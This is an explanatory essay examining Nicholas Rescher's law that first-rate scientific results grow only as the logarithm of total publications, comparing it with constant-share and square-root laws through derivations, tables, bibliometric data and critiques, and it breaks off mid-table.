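# Do First-Rate Scientific Results Grow Only as the Logarithm of Total Output?

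## Growing output and the question of how much of it is first-rate

In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed the law of logarithmic returns, which states that the number of first-rate scientific results grows only as the logarithm of the total number of publications. If he was right, a literature that grows by a steady percentage each year yields major findings at a constant rate, with as many per decade when it contains a million papers as when it contained a thousand.

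Two other views compete with his. One holds that first-rate work is a fixed share of all work, so doubling the number of papers doubles the number of major findings. The other holds that the number of important works is about the square root of the total, so it grows faster than the logarithm but more slowly than the total. The disagreement overlaps with a dispute among sociologists over whether modest papers by average scientists contribute to major advances at all.

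Rescher (2003), in *Epistemology*, calls an insight "first-rate" only if it fundamentally improves our picture of nature. He judges a result by how much of the textbook scientists would have to rewrite if they had to give it up: the whole book, a chapter, a paragraph or only a footnote.

### How fast the literature grows

Rescher estimated that the printed scientific literature grew by about 5 percent a year over two centuries. At that rate it doubles in about fifteen years and grows tenfold in roughly half a century. This growth is exponential, so the yearly increase itself keeps getting larger. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1965) had reported growth by a factor of a little under a million over nearly 300 years, which is about twenty doublings, also one every fifteen years.

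Output is still growing at much the same rate. *Discovery* (2026), a report from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), gives a world total of 2.19 million science and engineering articles for 2014 and 3.53 million for 2024. That is growth of about 4.9 percent a year, which doubles output in a little under fifteen years. China and India account for about two-thirds of the increase, while American output rose by less than 3 percent over the decade.

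Price did not think such growth could last. He wrote that if it continued long enough, it would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", and he expected science to hit a ceiling within a century. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, see no sign of the ceiling yet. In the Web of Science, a large bibliographic database, annual output grew by 5.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2021, and almost 80 million papers have appeared since Price's book of 1963. They also cite a study that found linear growth from 1800 to 2020, but this is hard to reconcile with a 61 percent rise in the last ten years. Whether growth is linear or exponential still matters for Rescher, because his constant supply of major findings depends on exponential growth in the literature.

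Paper counts are only a rough measure of research effort. Rescher would also accept the number of workdays investigators put in, or the money they spend. These measures can grow at different rates. Between 2000 and 2021, according to Tijssen and colleagues, papers and university research spending both roughly tripled, while the number of researchers in the OECD countries doubled. Fraud also inflates the paper count. NCSES warns about AI-generated results and about paper mills, which produce fake articles and sell authorship of them. It cites an estimate that the mills' output doubles every year and a half. Fake papers add no knowledge, so they lower the first-rate share of the literature, whatever law holds for genuine papers.

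### Uneven importance, and citations as a stand-in

A few papers matter much more than the rest, and the usual evidence for this is how citations are distributed. In *StatCite* (2026), a dataset of articles from statistics and data science journals, about 20 percent of the articles receive about 80 percent of the citations. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers 1,046 papers from a Brazilian conference on artificial intelligence. Their mean citation count is 6.5, but half have two or fewer and three-quarters have at most six. The top 1 percent, about ten papers, hold 27 percent of all the citations. When citations are this concentrated, growth figures for the whole literature are compatible with almost any trend in the number of major results.

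Researchers use citation counts because databases supply them for millions of papers and because they roughly reflect how much other scientists have used a piece of work. Citation counts have several faults as a measure of importance, and two of these directly affect the choice between the laws.

Physics Today's *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* found that papers gain new citations at a rate almost proportional to the number they already have. A paper with 100 citations therefore gains new ones about ten times as fast as a paper with 10. This pattern would appear if physicists kept finding better papers useful, but also if they cited papers mainly because other physicists had. Citation counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, so a tenfold gap in citations may reflect a much smaller gap in importance.

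Citing habits also change. Tijssen and colleagues found that the proportion of papers with at least one citation rose steadily over twenty years, to about 80 percent. If scientists cite more freely than they used to, more papers will pass a fixed threshold, such as 100 citations, even if the papers are no better.

One common remedy is to rank papers only against others from the same field and year. NCSES does this when it defines a "highly cited" article as one in the top 1 percent. The measure works well for comparing countries. Of papers published in 2022, 1.7 percent of American ones were highly cited, compared with 1.3 percent of Chinese ones. But it can't show whether first-rate work keeps up with total output, because the world share is 1 percent by definition. When annual output rose from 2.19 to 3.53 million articles, the number of highly cited ones had to rise from about 22,000 to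 about 35,000, regardless of their quality.

### The three laws

Let I stand for the stock, meaning all the papers a field has accumulated by a given date, and K for the number of first-rate results among them.

- On the constant-share view, K = aI, where a is a fixed fraction. Doubling the stock doubles K.
- On the square-root law, K = √I. Doubling K takes four times the stock.
- On the law of logarithmic returns, K = c log I. Each tenfold growth of the stock adds the same amount, c, to K.

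The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number. The logarithm of 100 is 2, because 100 is 10 × 10, and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying any number by ten therefore adds only 1 to its logarithm. The multiplier c sets the unit of counting. Rescher usually leaves it out and writes K = log I. He derives the formula from the idea that the significance of new information depends on its size relative to the information already in hand.

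Square roots and logarithms are easy to confuse because both fall further and further behind the stock as it grows. Wagner-Döbler (2001) points out in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* that they are different functions, and the difference between them becomes very large. Rescher himself confuses the two when he writes, twice, that doubling knowledge takes four times as much information, which is the square-root law. Under his own logarithmic formula, doubling knowledge (K) means squaring the stock, so K is 2 at 100 papers and reaches 4 only at 10,000.

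The table compares the three. With a = 0.1 and c = 5, every column starts from 10 first-rate results in a stock of 100 papers. The values of a and c are arbitrary, so only the growth down each column matters. The percentages are first-rate results as a share of the stock.

| Stock of papers (I) | Constant share (K = 0.1 I) | Square root (K = √I) | Logarithm (K = 5 log I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
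| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 32 (3.2%) | 15 (1.5%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 316 (0.3%) | 25 (0.025%) |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 1,000 (0.1%) | 30 (0.003%) |

As the stock grows ten-thousandfold, first-rate results grow by the same factor if they are a constant share of it, a hundredfold if they grow as its square root, and only threefold if they grow as its logarithm.

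### Stock and annual output, number and share

All three formulas concern the stock. People who discuss the growth of science often confuse this with annual output, the number of papers published in one year. The confusion matters little while growth is steadily exponential, because annual output is then a fixed percentage of the stock and both grow at the same rate. At 5 percent a year, a field needs about 47 years to go from 1,000 papers to 10,000, and another 47 to go from 10,000 to 100,000. The logarithmic law, with the multiplier used in the table, gives five new first-rate results in each period, although scientists write 9,000 papers in the first and 90,000 in the second.

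The distinction starts to matter when growth changes pace. If annual output levels off, the stock still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year. First-rate results then keep arriving at the same rate as before if they are a constant share of output, but more and more slowly if they follow the logarithmic law. Rescher predicted a continual slowing of science once society stops increasing what it spends on research.

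Suppose instead that output jumps suddenly. A field with a stock of 100,000 papers has been adding 5,000 a year and begins to add 50,000. Annual output has risen tenfold, but after a year the stock has grown only by half, to 150,000. Under the logarithmic law, that first year yields about eight times the usual number of first-rate results, close to the tenfold increase that a constant share would give. If output stays at 50,000 a year, the gain shrinks as the stock grows, and by the tenth year the field produces less than twice its old annual number of first-rate results. Mistakenly applying the logarithm to annual output instead of the stock would give a gain of only about 27 percent from the first year on. The logarithmic law therefore predicts many more first-rate results per paper from a short burst of extra research than from a long campaign.

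People similarly confuse the number of first-rate results with their share of the total. In the square-root column of the table, the share falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent while the number rises from 10 to 1,000. A scientist who complains that less and less of the literature is worth reading may be right, even if major discoveries are coming faster than ever. A falling share counts against the constant-share view, but it fits the other two views equally well.

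One can distinguish these possibilities by counting the first-rate results that appear each year. If the literature doubles every fifteen years, the annual number of first-rate results also doubles every fifteen years under a constant share, doubles every thirty under the square-root law, and stays flat under the logarithmic law. Over a century these counts diverge widely, so a good count of major discoveries should in principle decide between them, provided the people counting apply the same standard throughout.

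Which law holds matters in practice because some people now expect AI to compress a century of science into a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimates that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), which is itself cautious about such forecasts. Kevin Weil of OpenAI has spoken of doing the next 25 years of science in five (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). In *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), 98 percent of survey respondents said they think AI will raise the rate of discovery in their field, although the study drew on scientists who had already enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. These forecasts are about discoveries, but AI affects the volume of work first.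 *AI in Science*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), found that scientists who use AI already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. How much progress the extra volume would bring depends on the law. If major findings are a constant share of output, ten times today's annual output, kept up for ten years, would yield a hundred years' worth of major findings at today's pace. Under the logarithmic law, producing that many findings would take vastly more output.

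## Rescher's argument for logarithmic returns

Rescher set out the law in *Scientific Progress* (1978) and returned to it in *Epistemology* (2003). In *Epistemetrics* (2006), which he admits owes a great deal to the 1978 book, he tried to found a general science of measuring knowledge. Across the three books he gives two arguments for the law. The first defines knowledge in terms of information and derives the logarithm from that definition, but the derivation has a serious gap. The second starts from the rising cost of scientific instruments. It is a better argument, but whether it leads to a logarithm depends on where in nature the discoveries lie.

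### From information to knowledge

Rescher defines information as any collection of statements that people suppose to be correct. Knowledge is the important part of it, so someone who has memorised only trivia has plenty of information but almost no knowledge. Knowledge in this sense need not be true. Scientists have given up many of their best theories, and Rescher requires only that a claim be the best available estimate of the truth. He uses the volume of a field's literature as a rough measure of information, and this volume is the stock I.

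He then makes two assumptions:

- New information counts as knowledge only if its significance exceeds a fixed threshold, q.
- The significance of new information is its size divided by the size of the information already in hand, written ΔI/I. A hundred new papers have a significance of 10 percent in a field with 1,000 papers, and of 1 percent in a field with 10,000.

From these he concludes that K = ∫ dI/I = log I. The integral adds up many small additions to the stock, each divided by the size of the stock at the time. Suppose papers arrive one by one in a field that already has 100. The next paper contributes 1/100, the one after it 1/101, and so on. These contributions total about 2.3 by the time the field has 1,000 papers. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 contributes another 2.3, but takes 9,000 papers instead of 900. K rises by the same amount each time the stock grows tenfold, as a logarithm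 does. Dividing by 2.3 converts the result to the base-10 logarithm.

### Rescher's comparisons

Rescher supports the formula with comparisons from games, old manuscripts, air pumps and psychology. Only some of them lead to a logarithm.

In Twenty Questions, one yes-or-no question divides the possible answers into two groups, two questions divide them into four, and twenty divide them into about a million. Likewise, n two-way descriptors, such as hot or cold, yield 2^n possible descriptions. Each new descriptor adds one unit of knowledge and doubles what Rescher calls the available information, so knowledge is the logarithm of information. The mathematics is right, but "information" now means the number of possible descriptions, and scientists do not publish a paper for each one. When chemists learned to tell acids from bases, for example, they could give twice as many descriptions, but the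 chemical literature did not double as a result.

In another example, Rescher notes that n concepts can form n² pairs. Doubling the concepts quadruples the pairs, so in this example knowledge grows as the square root of information. This may be where he got his mistaken remark that doubling knowledge takes four times the information.

In Rescher's example of a damaged manuscript, a scholar can work out the phrases from 70 percent of the letters, the sentences from 70 percent of the phrases, and the message from 70 percent of the sentences. About a third of the letters (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) are therefore enough. This shows how redundant information is, as Rescher says, but a text ten times as long needs ten times as many legible letters, so the necessary part is a constant share of the whole.

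He also compares research to pumping air out of a vessel. The first 90 percent comes out easily, the next 9 percent takes as much work again, and so does the next 0.9 percent. These returns diminish faster than logarithmic ones. The total removed can never pass 100 percent, but a logarithm grows without limit, and Rescher insists that scientific progress has no ceiling either.

The comparisons from psychology are closest to his derivation. The historian Edward Gibbon observed that a year is perhaps a tenth of what a person of twenty can remember, but only a fortieth of what a person of fifty can. If the felt length of a year is its share of remembered life, the felt length of a whole life grows as the logarithm of the years. Rescher names the law after Gibbon in *Epistemetrics*. He also cites the Weber-Fechner law, under which a stimulus must grow by equal multiples to produce equal steps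 of sensation. For example, a person holding a light weight will notice a small addition that they would miss when holding a heavy one.

These examples show how large an addition seems to someone who already has a lot. A year has as many days at fifty as at twenty. Similarly, a discovery may seem small next to a huge literature but still change science as much as an earlier one did.

Rescher gives another argument for a logarithm in *Asking for More Than Truth*, the opening chapter of *Epistemetrics*. He starts from the physicist Pierre Duhem's idea that people can make a claim more precise only by making it less certain. One can be fairly sure that a tree is 25 feet high, give or take 5, and completely sure that its height is between an inch and 100 yards. Rescher writes this as a rule that certainty times detail cannot exceed a constant. The boundary of what people can know is then a curve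 of the form y = c/x, and the area under such a curve grows as a logarithm. He concludes that the body of high-quality information has a logarithmic measure. But x in this formula stands for certainty or detail, not the number of papers, so the result doesn't show what happens to knowledge when the literature grows.

### The gap in the derivation

The two assumptions, taken literally, do not lead to a logarithm. Suppose all papers are the same size and the threshold is 1 percent. In a field with 50 papers, the next one adds 2 percent and counts as knowledge. Once the field has 100 papers, the next adds only 1 percent, which does not exceed the threshold. No later paper will qualify either, so K stays at 100. A lower threshold only postpones this; at 0.1 percent, K stops at 1,000.

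Letting papers differ in size hardly helps. Almost 80 million papers have appeared since 1963, so a finding that added 1 percent to the total would have to be as long as 800,000 papers. Rescher himself gives relativity as an example of an important truth, and Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity ran to about thirty pages.

Rescher says that only significant information is knowledge, but his integral counts every addition, however small, in proportion to its significance. This is why he gets the logarithm, and the threshold q does not appear in the final formula.

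One can still get the logarithm by counting one unit of knowledge each time the whole stock grows by 1 percent, instead of asking whether a single paper adds 1 percent. Tenfold growth then yields about 231 units, because multiplying 1.01 by itself 231 times gives roughly 10. A field therefore gains about 231 units as it grows from 100 papers to 1,000, and the same number as it grows from a million to ten million. The threshold now has a role, but only in setting the size of the unit. With a threshold of 10 percent, tenfold growth would yield about 24 units.

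This version assumes what Rescher wanted to prove. If a unit of knowledge is a 1 percent growth of the literature, K grows logarithmically whatever scientists discover. Two fields that each grow from 1,000 papers to 2,000 both gain 70 units, even if one produces relativity and the other produces nothing of interest. To make the law a claim about science, Rescher would need an independent way of recognising first-rate results, and evidence that each 1 percent growth of the literature produces the same number of them, whether that growth takes ten papers or ten thousand.

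Rescher was aware of some of this. In a note to *Epistemology*, he grants that his reasoning is circular, since the law explains the historical record and the record is his evidence for the law. He considers this normal in science, and harmless provided the law also makes predictions. The record includes such things as prizes and the size of encyclopedias, and he predicts that science will slow down when its funding stops growing. In the preface to *Epistemetrics*, he also accepts that one could fairly call his treatment of quantities qualitative. On that reading, K = log I is a proposal about the general shape of scientific progress, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer a logarithm to a square root.

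### The seismological standard

Rescher does have an independent standard of importance, which is how much of the textbook scientists would have to rewrite without a given result. He calls this standard seismological and compares it to the Richter scale. A first-rate result is near the top of the scale.

This is much closer than ΔI/I to what people ordinarily mean by a major discovery. It also avoids the problem of the threshold, because a thirty-page paper can overturn a textbook however large the literature has become. But it does not lead to the logarithm, because the importance of a result no longer depends on the size of the stock, and so nothing follows about how often important results turn up as the stock grows. The fact that the scale goes up by powers of ten doesn't change this. Seismologists grade earthquakes on such a scale, and they still record about twice as many above magnitude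 7 if they watch for twice as long.

A reviewer of *Epistemetrics* complained that Rescher keeps changing what he means by knowledge. Sometimes he means truth that improves understanding, sometimes information that forms an organised system, and sometimes simply high-quality information. The reviewer suspected that each of his laws might need a different meaning. This is a fair objection to the derivation, which starts with importance and ends up measuring text. Rescher's best reply would be to settle on the seismological meaning and claim the law for that alone. He seems to have seen the difficulty himself. In *Quality Retardation*, a later chapter of the same book, Rescher (2006) calls equating knowledge with first-rate information "something of an oversimplification", because findings come in many sizes. He then claims that higher-grade findings accumulate more slowly.

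The same reviewer objected to measuring importance by use. Rescher regards theories as tools and judges a tool by how often people have occasion to use it, so he thinks citations and textbook space are a guide to importance. But a tool that is the only one for its job may matter more than one in daily use that has plenty of substitutes. Scientists may also cite someone at length to discredit him as a charlatan. If Rescher replies that he means citations in an ideal textbook, free of fashion and quarrels, somebody must already judge importance to decide what belongs in it.

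The seismological test handles these cases better than citation counts do. Giving up an irreplaceable theory would bring down everything that relies on it, even if few people cite it, whereas scientists could swap one interchangeable method for another and carry on. Nothing would collapse if the charlatan's papers disappeared. Rescher himself claims only that citations measure importance approximately. The seismological test, however, needs expert judges, who may disagree, because no database records what would collapse without a given theory.

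### The rising cost of instruments

Rescher's other argument does not depend on a definition of knowledge. In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) compares research to exploring a territory made up of physical conditions, such as temperature, pressure and field strength. People began with the conditions around them, which they could study with their unaided senses. Once they had found what there was to find there, they needed instruments to reach higher energies and lower temperatures and to detect fainter signals. He borrows the astronomer Arthur Eddington's image of a fisherman who gets a false idea of what lives in the sea because his net, with its two-inch mesh, never catches smaller fish.

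Rescher argues that scientific instruments improve by levels, each roughly ten times as powerful as the last, and that each level makes only a limited number of major findings possible. Scientists eventually exhaust these findings, which he calls discovery saturation, and must move up a level to make more. Each level costs far more than the one below it.

Suppose the first level costs $1 million, each further level costs ten times as much as the last, and every level yields five first-rate results. After four levels, scientists have spent $1.111 billion and have 20 results. The next five will cost $10 billion. This is the logarithmic law, with money in place of papers. Unlike the derivation from ΔI/I, this version could turn out to be false, because it depends on every level yielding the same number of results. The table shows what happens if higher levels yield more.

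| Total spent ($ million) | Results if every level yields five | Results if the yield rises about threefold per level | Results if the yield rises tenfold per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 10 | 21 | 55 |
| 111 | 15 | 71 | 555 |
| 1,111 | 20 | 229 | 5,555 |

If each new level yields the same number of discoveries, first-rate results grow as the logarithm of spending. If the yield rises by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) from one level to the next, results grow in the long run as the square root of spending. If it rises tenfold, they grow in proportion to spending. All three laws are therefore compatible with expensive instruments and exhausted levels, and which one holds depends on how many discoveries each new level opens up.

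Rescher answers that nature spreads its processes evenly over the whole range of conditions, since it would be strange if everything interesting happened near everyday conditions. But "evenly" has more than one meaning. If there are as many discoveries between 100 and 1,000 degrees as between 1,000 and 10,000, each level has the same yield and returns are logarithmic. If there are equally many for every degree, the higher range contains ten times as many because it is ten times as wide, and a tenfold rise in cost would bring a tenfold rise in discoveries. Rescher needs the first meaning, but the reason he gives does not favour it over the second.

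Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, reaches the same law for research problems in general. He predicts logarithmic returns in any area with many one-off problems that have little in common, including industrial innovation and political lobbying. He finds support in data on drug approvals and the history of research. The pattern would follow if the difficulty of problems varied over many orders of magnitude, with as many problems needing between one and ten years of work as between ten and a hundred. People who solved the easy ones first would then get the same number of solutions from each tenfold increase in effort. This is again an assumption about how problems are distributed, but one can check this one by looking at how much work past solutions took.

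Rescher traces the general idea to the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that "with every advance [in science] the difficulty of the task is increased". Rescher calls this Planck's principle, though he notes that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had similar ideas earlier. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* cites Peirce's 1879 essay on the economy of research. Rescher stresses that later scientists spend more to get results of the same importance, not to do better science, because earlier scientists have already found the easy results.

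Rescher's evidence for rising costs is mostly about budgets. American spending on research and development grew by about 10 percent a year after the Second World War. A 1950s study by Raymond Ewell estimated that the country spent close to $40 billion on it between 1776 and 1954, half of that after 1948. Foss (1981), in *Nicholas Rescher Scientific Progress*, recommended H. W. Menard's 1971 book on the growth of science as an especially good source of supporting data. But Rescher also cites Menard's book for the fact that the whole federal budget had grown by 9 percent a year for more than a century. The government was spending more on nearly everything. Research budgets would grow if each discovery cost more, but also if a richer country bought more research. To tell which happened, one has to calculate the spending per discovery, which again requires counting discoveries.

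Rescher accepts that scientific instruments get cheaper with time, as other manufactured goods do, but thinks this happens too late to help researchers. His example is the emanation electroscope, a device from around 1900 for measuring how fast a radioactive gas such as thorium emanation decays. It reached graduate teaching in the mid-1930s and college courses by 1949, and a cheap version for high schools followed. By then researchers had long moved on to other equipment. Because researchers rarely repeat the same work, they gain little from mass production. Computers are a large exception, since they are frontier instruments in most sciences and the cost of a calculation has fallen for decades while researchers have gone on using them.

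New fields are another difficulty. Rescher concedes in a note that his argument requires the number of relevant physical dimensions to be finite. If there were always another dimension to explore, scientists could leave the expensive frontier and work where cheap instruments could still produce discoveries. The law is therefore more plausible for a mature field than for science as a whole, where researchers can found new fields.

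Rescher holds that when new data force scientists to revise a theory, the new theory is more complex than the old one. In a related objection, the reviewer of *Epistemetrics* doubted that this is true of electromagnetic theory, or of the idea that light is both wave and particle, since a new concept can remove many old complications. If breakthroughs often simplify theories in this way, the next discovery may require fewer resources.

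Rescher reasonably replies that science becomes simpler in places while becoming more complex overall. Physicists may derive more and more from a few principles, but the mathematics gets harder and the training longer. He compares this with cars, which have become easier to drive and harder to build. He also points to the growing number of specialties. A register kept by the US National Science Foundation listed 90 in physics in 1954 and 210 in 1970. This supports his claim that science grows more complex, but it does not fit his claim that knowledge grows by a constant amount each year. The number of specialties rose by more than 5 percent a year, about as fast as the literature. Either specialties are a poor measure of knowledge, or knowledge was growing exponentially too.

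### Steady progress and the coming slowdown

If the law holds, how fast K grows depends on how fast the stock grows. When the stock grows exponentially, I is proportional to e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t the number of years. The logarithm of e^(gt) is gt, so K rises by the same amount every year, which is the steady progress that Rescher sees in modern science.

Rescher did not expect exponential growth to continue. If annual output becomes constant, the stock is proportional to t, K grows as log t, and the rate of progress falls as 1/t. A field that produced the same number of papers every year from its beginning would gain as much knowledge between its tenth year and its hundredth as between its first and its tenth.

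Real science would slow down more gradually than this, because it would already have a large stock when growth stopped. At 5 percent growth, a year's output is about a twentieth of the stock. If output then stayed constant, the stock would increase each year by a twentieth of its size when growth stopped, and the rate of first-rate results t years later would be proportional to 1/(20 + t). That rate would fall to half its old level after 20 years, a quarter after 60 and a tenth after 180. Those 180 years would produce as many first-rate results as 47 years of 5 percent growth.

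Goudge (1981), in *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research*, called the 1978 book "a bold and remarkable attempt" to quantify the subject. He summed up its forecast as science approaching zero growth in the long run, which describes the rate of progress. Rescher points out that the total still grows without limit, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number, even though its terms shrink towards zero.

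He therefore denied that science was coming to an end. The biologist Gunther Stent had argued in 1969 that genetics had nearly reached its goal and that physics also faced limits. Rescher replied that later discoveries need not be smaller, since each new range of conditions may force scientists to change their basic ideas. In *Priceless Knowledge?*, he argues that the limit is what societies can afford. He thought people would come to see the five centuries after about 1650 as a single episode of explosive growth, like the Industrial Revolution. He believed one could forecast how much science would discover after that, but not what it would discover.

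This forecast was supposed to keep his argument from being circular, but nobody can test it yet because world output is still growing by about 5 percent a year. Even a clear slowdown under constant output would not establish the logarithmic law, because the square-root law also implies a slowdown, though a milder one. After 60 years of constant output, first-rate results would arrive at half the old rate under the square-root law and at a quarter of it under the logarithmic law.

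## The square-root law and Rescher's graded levels of quality

The square-root law is milder than the law of logarithmic returns, and Rescher accepts it for work that is important but not first-rate. The usual argument for the square-root law starts from how many papers each scientist writes, and works only if the standard for eminence rises as the field grows.

### Galton, Price and "Rousseau's law"

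In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the Victorian scientist Francis Galton used a biographical dictionary and newspaper obituaries to estimate that about 250 men in every million were eminent, a constant share. In the chapter "Galton Revisited" of *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price held instead that the total number of scientists rises roughly as the square of the number of good ones. A country that wanted five times as many good scientists would then need twenty-five times as many scientists altogether.

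Rescher calls the relation "Rousseau's law", after the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In *Rousseau's law*, a query to a mailing list on the measurement of science, Furner (2002) asked where the name came from. The linguist George Zipf had written in 1949 that people often credited Rousseau with the statement, though it was hard to find a specific reference. Rescher repeated the attribution in 1978, and a dictionary of bibliometrics later cited both men. Price does not mention Rousseau.

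The mathematician Ronald Rousseau (2002) replied that the source is Book III of *The Social Contract* (1762), which does contain a square root. There the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau wants the government to be the mean proportional between the citizens as a body, who make the laws, and the individual subject, who obeys them. With 10,000 citizens the mean proportional is 100, because 10,000 is to 100 as 100 is to 1. But the philosopher attributes the square-root rule to an imaginary critic who wants to ridicule his system. He answers that he used the number of people only as an example, and that "moral quantities do not allow of geometrical accuracy". Furner checked the passage and found no evidence that Jean-Jacques Rousseau had stated the law. The passage is also about the size of a government, not the number of talented citizens.

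### Lotka's law and the rising bar

The mathematical argument begins with Lotka's law, which states that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) describes how Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, found this pattern in 1926. He counted the publications of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and the contributions of physicists listed in a historical table of physics. Under the law, for every 100 authors with a single paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645, so authors with a single paper make up 1/1.645 of the total, or 61 percent.

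Under Lotka's law, a fixed threshold for eminence selects a constant share of authors. If an author needs at least ten papers to count as eminent, about 6 percent qualify, whether the field has a thousand authors or a million.

The number of qualifying authors grows as the square root of the field's size only if the threshold rises with the field. When n is large, about 0.61/n of authors have at least n papers. If a field has N authors and the threshold is √N papers, about 0.61N/√N = 0.61√N authors qualify.

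| Authors in the field (N) | Authors with at least 10 papers | Rising bar (√N papers) | Authors who reach the rising bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 639 | 100 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 63,900 | 1,000 | 608 |

The square root comes entirely from the threshold for eminence rising with the size of the field. An author with 100 papers just qualifies as eminent in a field of 10,000, but would need 1,000 papers in a field of a million.

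Price let the bar rise because he picked out the elite by its share of the work. In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), he states his law this way: the top √N authors write at least half of all the papers. A slightly simplified version of Lotka's law shows why. Suppose that in a field of 10,000 authors the most prolific has 10,000 papers, the second has half as many, the third a third as many, and so on down to the last, who has one. Together they have about 97,900 papers, of which the top 100 authors wrote about 51,900, or 53 percent. With the same pattern in a field of a million authors, the top 1,000 wrote 52 percent.

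The rule works because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/r grows roughly as the logarithm of r, and the logarithm of √N is half the logarithm of N. In larger fields, the top authors are even more prolific, so a smaller share of authors produces half the papers.

### How success breeds success

Price also proposed a mechanism, which he called cumulative advantage. In his model, each author has an urn with one red ball and one black. Drawing a red ball represents a success, such as publishing another paper. The author then puts the ball back, adds another red one and draws again. Drawing the black ball ends the process. Half the authors fail on the first draw. Those who succeed have a two-thirds chance of success on the second draw and, if they succeed again, a three-quarters chance on the third. Of 10,000 authors, about 100 will have at least 99 successes.

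Every author in this model starts with an identical urn, so the elite is no more talented than anyone else. Real scientists differ in talent, but the model shows that a small group can write half the papers without doing better work. Price's law is about how many papers people write. To conclude from it that the number of important *works* is about the square root of the total, one must also assume that prolific authors write the important papers, and that important papers become rarer at the same rate as prolific authors.

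The model also fails at the top of the distribution. It implies that the most prolific of a million authors would have about a million papers, but the record Price knew of was 3,904, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell. Price acknowledged that the number of authors with at least n papers falls off at the top as 1/n², much faster than the 1/n that his law needs. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, found that Lotka had cut off a large part of his data at the productive end before deriving his law, which removed the authors who matter most for the square root.

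Price found a better fit for authors by starting each urn with two black balls and one red, and counting the author's first paper as already written. Two-thirds of authors then stop after one paper, and a sixth stop after two. The remaining sixth write half of all the papers. The most prolific of a million authors has about a thousand papers, which is much closer to the real record.

This improvement removes the square root. The authors who write half the papers are now a sixth of the total in a field of any size. If authors must instead have written √N papers to qualify, about two do, whether the field has 10,000 authors or a million. Price's law holds only in the limiting case of his theory, and he thought that real authors were some way from that limit. In *Price and Rousseau* (2002), Ronald Rousseau quotes the textbook he wrote with Leo Egghe, which calls Price's law "too simple" and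 cites two studies that had already shown this.

Price's model also contains a logarithm that one could mistake for Rescher's. If P journals are ranked by how often they are cited, the top r receive log r / log P of the citations. Price estimated that the 1,573 journals in the Science Citation Index of 1966, out of about 26,000, would cover 72 percent of the citable literature. He also calculated that someone who held the million most successful items in such a ranking would gain only 5 percent more by adding the next million. These returns diminish because each added item ranks below all the earlier ones. New research would follow the same pattern only if it always ranked below existing research, but a new paper can rank above all existing ones.

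### Rescher's levels of quality

Rescher assigns the square root and the logarithm to different levels of quality. Let Q be a field's total output, which is the stock I of the earlier formulas. The number of results at a given level is Q^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and a lower γ means a stricter standard. At γ = 1 every paper counts. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* refers to levels at 0.75 and 0.5, and the 0.5 level is the square-root law. A stock of 10,000 papers contains 1,000 results at the 0.75 level and 100 at the 0.5 level.

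Each level of quality grows at its own rate. If Q doubles every 15 years, Q^γ doubles every 15/γ years, which is 20 years at γ = 0.75 and 30 years at γ = 0.5. In *Epistemology*, Rescher gives important results a doubling time of "perhaps thirty years", twice that of the whole literature. He compares this figure to the historian Henry Adams's idea that progress doubles with each generation. He claims a constant pace only for first-rate results, which he also calls crucial insights.

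He calls this pattern quality retardation. Rescher writes in *Epistemetrics* that higher-quality elites are both more exclusive and slower growing, but a more exclusive group need not grow more slowly. The top 1 percent of papers is more exclusive than the top 10 percent, yet both grow at the same rate because each is a fixed share of the total. For quality retardation to occur, the best work must become an ever smaller share of the good work.

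Price's argument could produce such levels, since under Lotka's law the number of authors above a bar that rises as the fourth root of N grows as N^0.75. But it would not fit Rescher's seismological standard, under which the bar stays fixed however many papers scientists publish. Rescher then needs another reason to think that results above a fixed bar grow as the square root of total output, and historical counts are the obvious place to look.

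### Why the logarithm is not the next level

The powers themselves do not become a logarithm as γ approaches 0, even though first-rate results seem to be the limit of the levels on this scale. The doubling times keep getting longer, so growth looks as if it should settle into the constant annual pace that a logarithm gives. The table shows the powers for a stock of 10,000 papers and for one of a million, with a rescaled version in the last two columns.

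| γ | Doubling time (years) | Q^γ, 10,000 papers | Q^γ, 1,000,000 papers | (Q^γ − 1)/γ, 10,000 papers | (Q^γ − 1)/γ, 1,000,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 198 | 1,998 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 10 | 31.6 | 36 | 122 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 | 29.8 |
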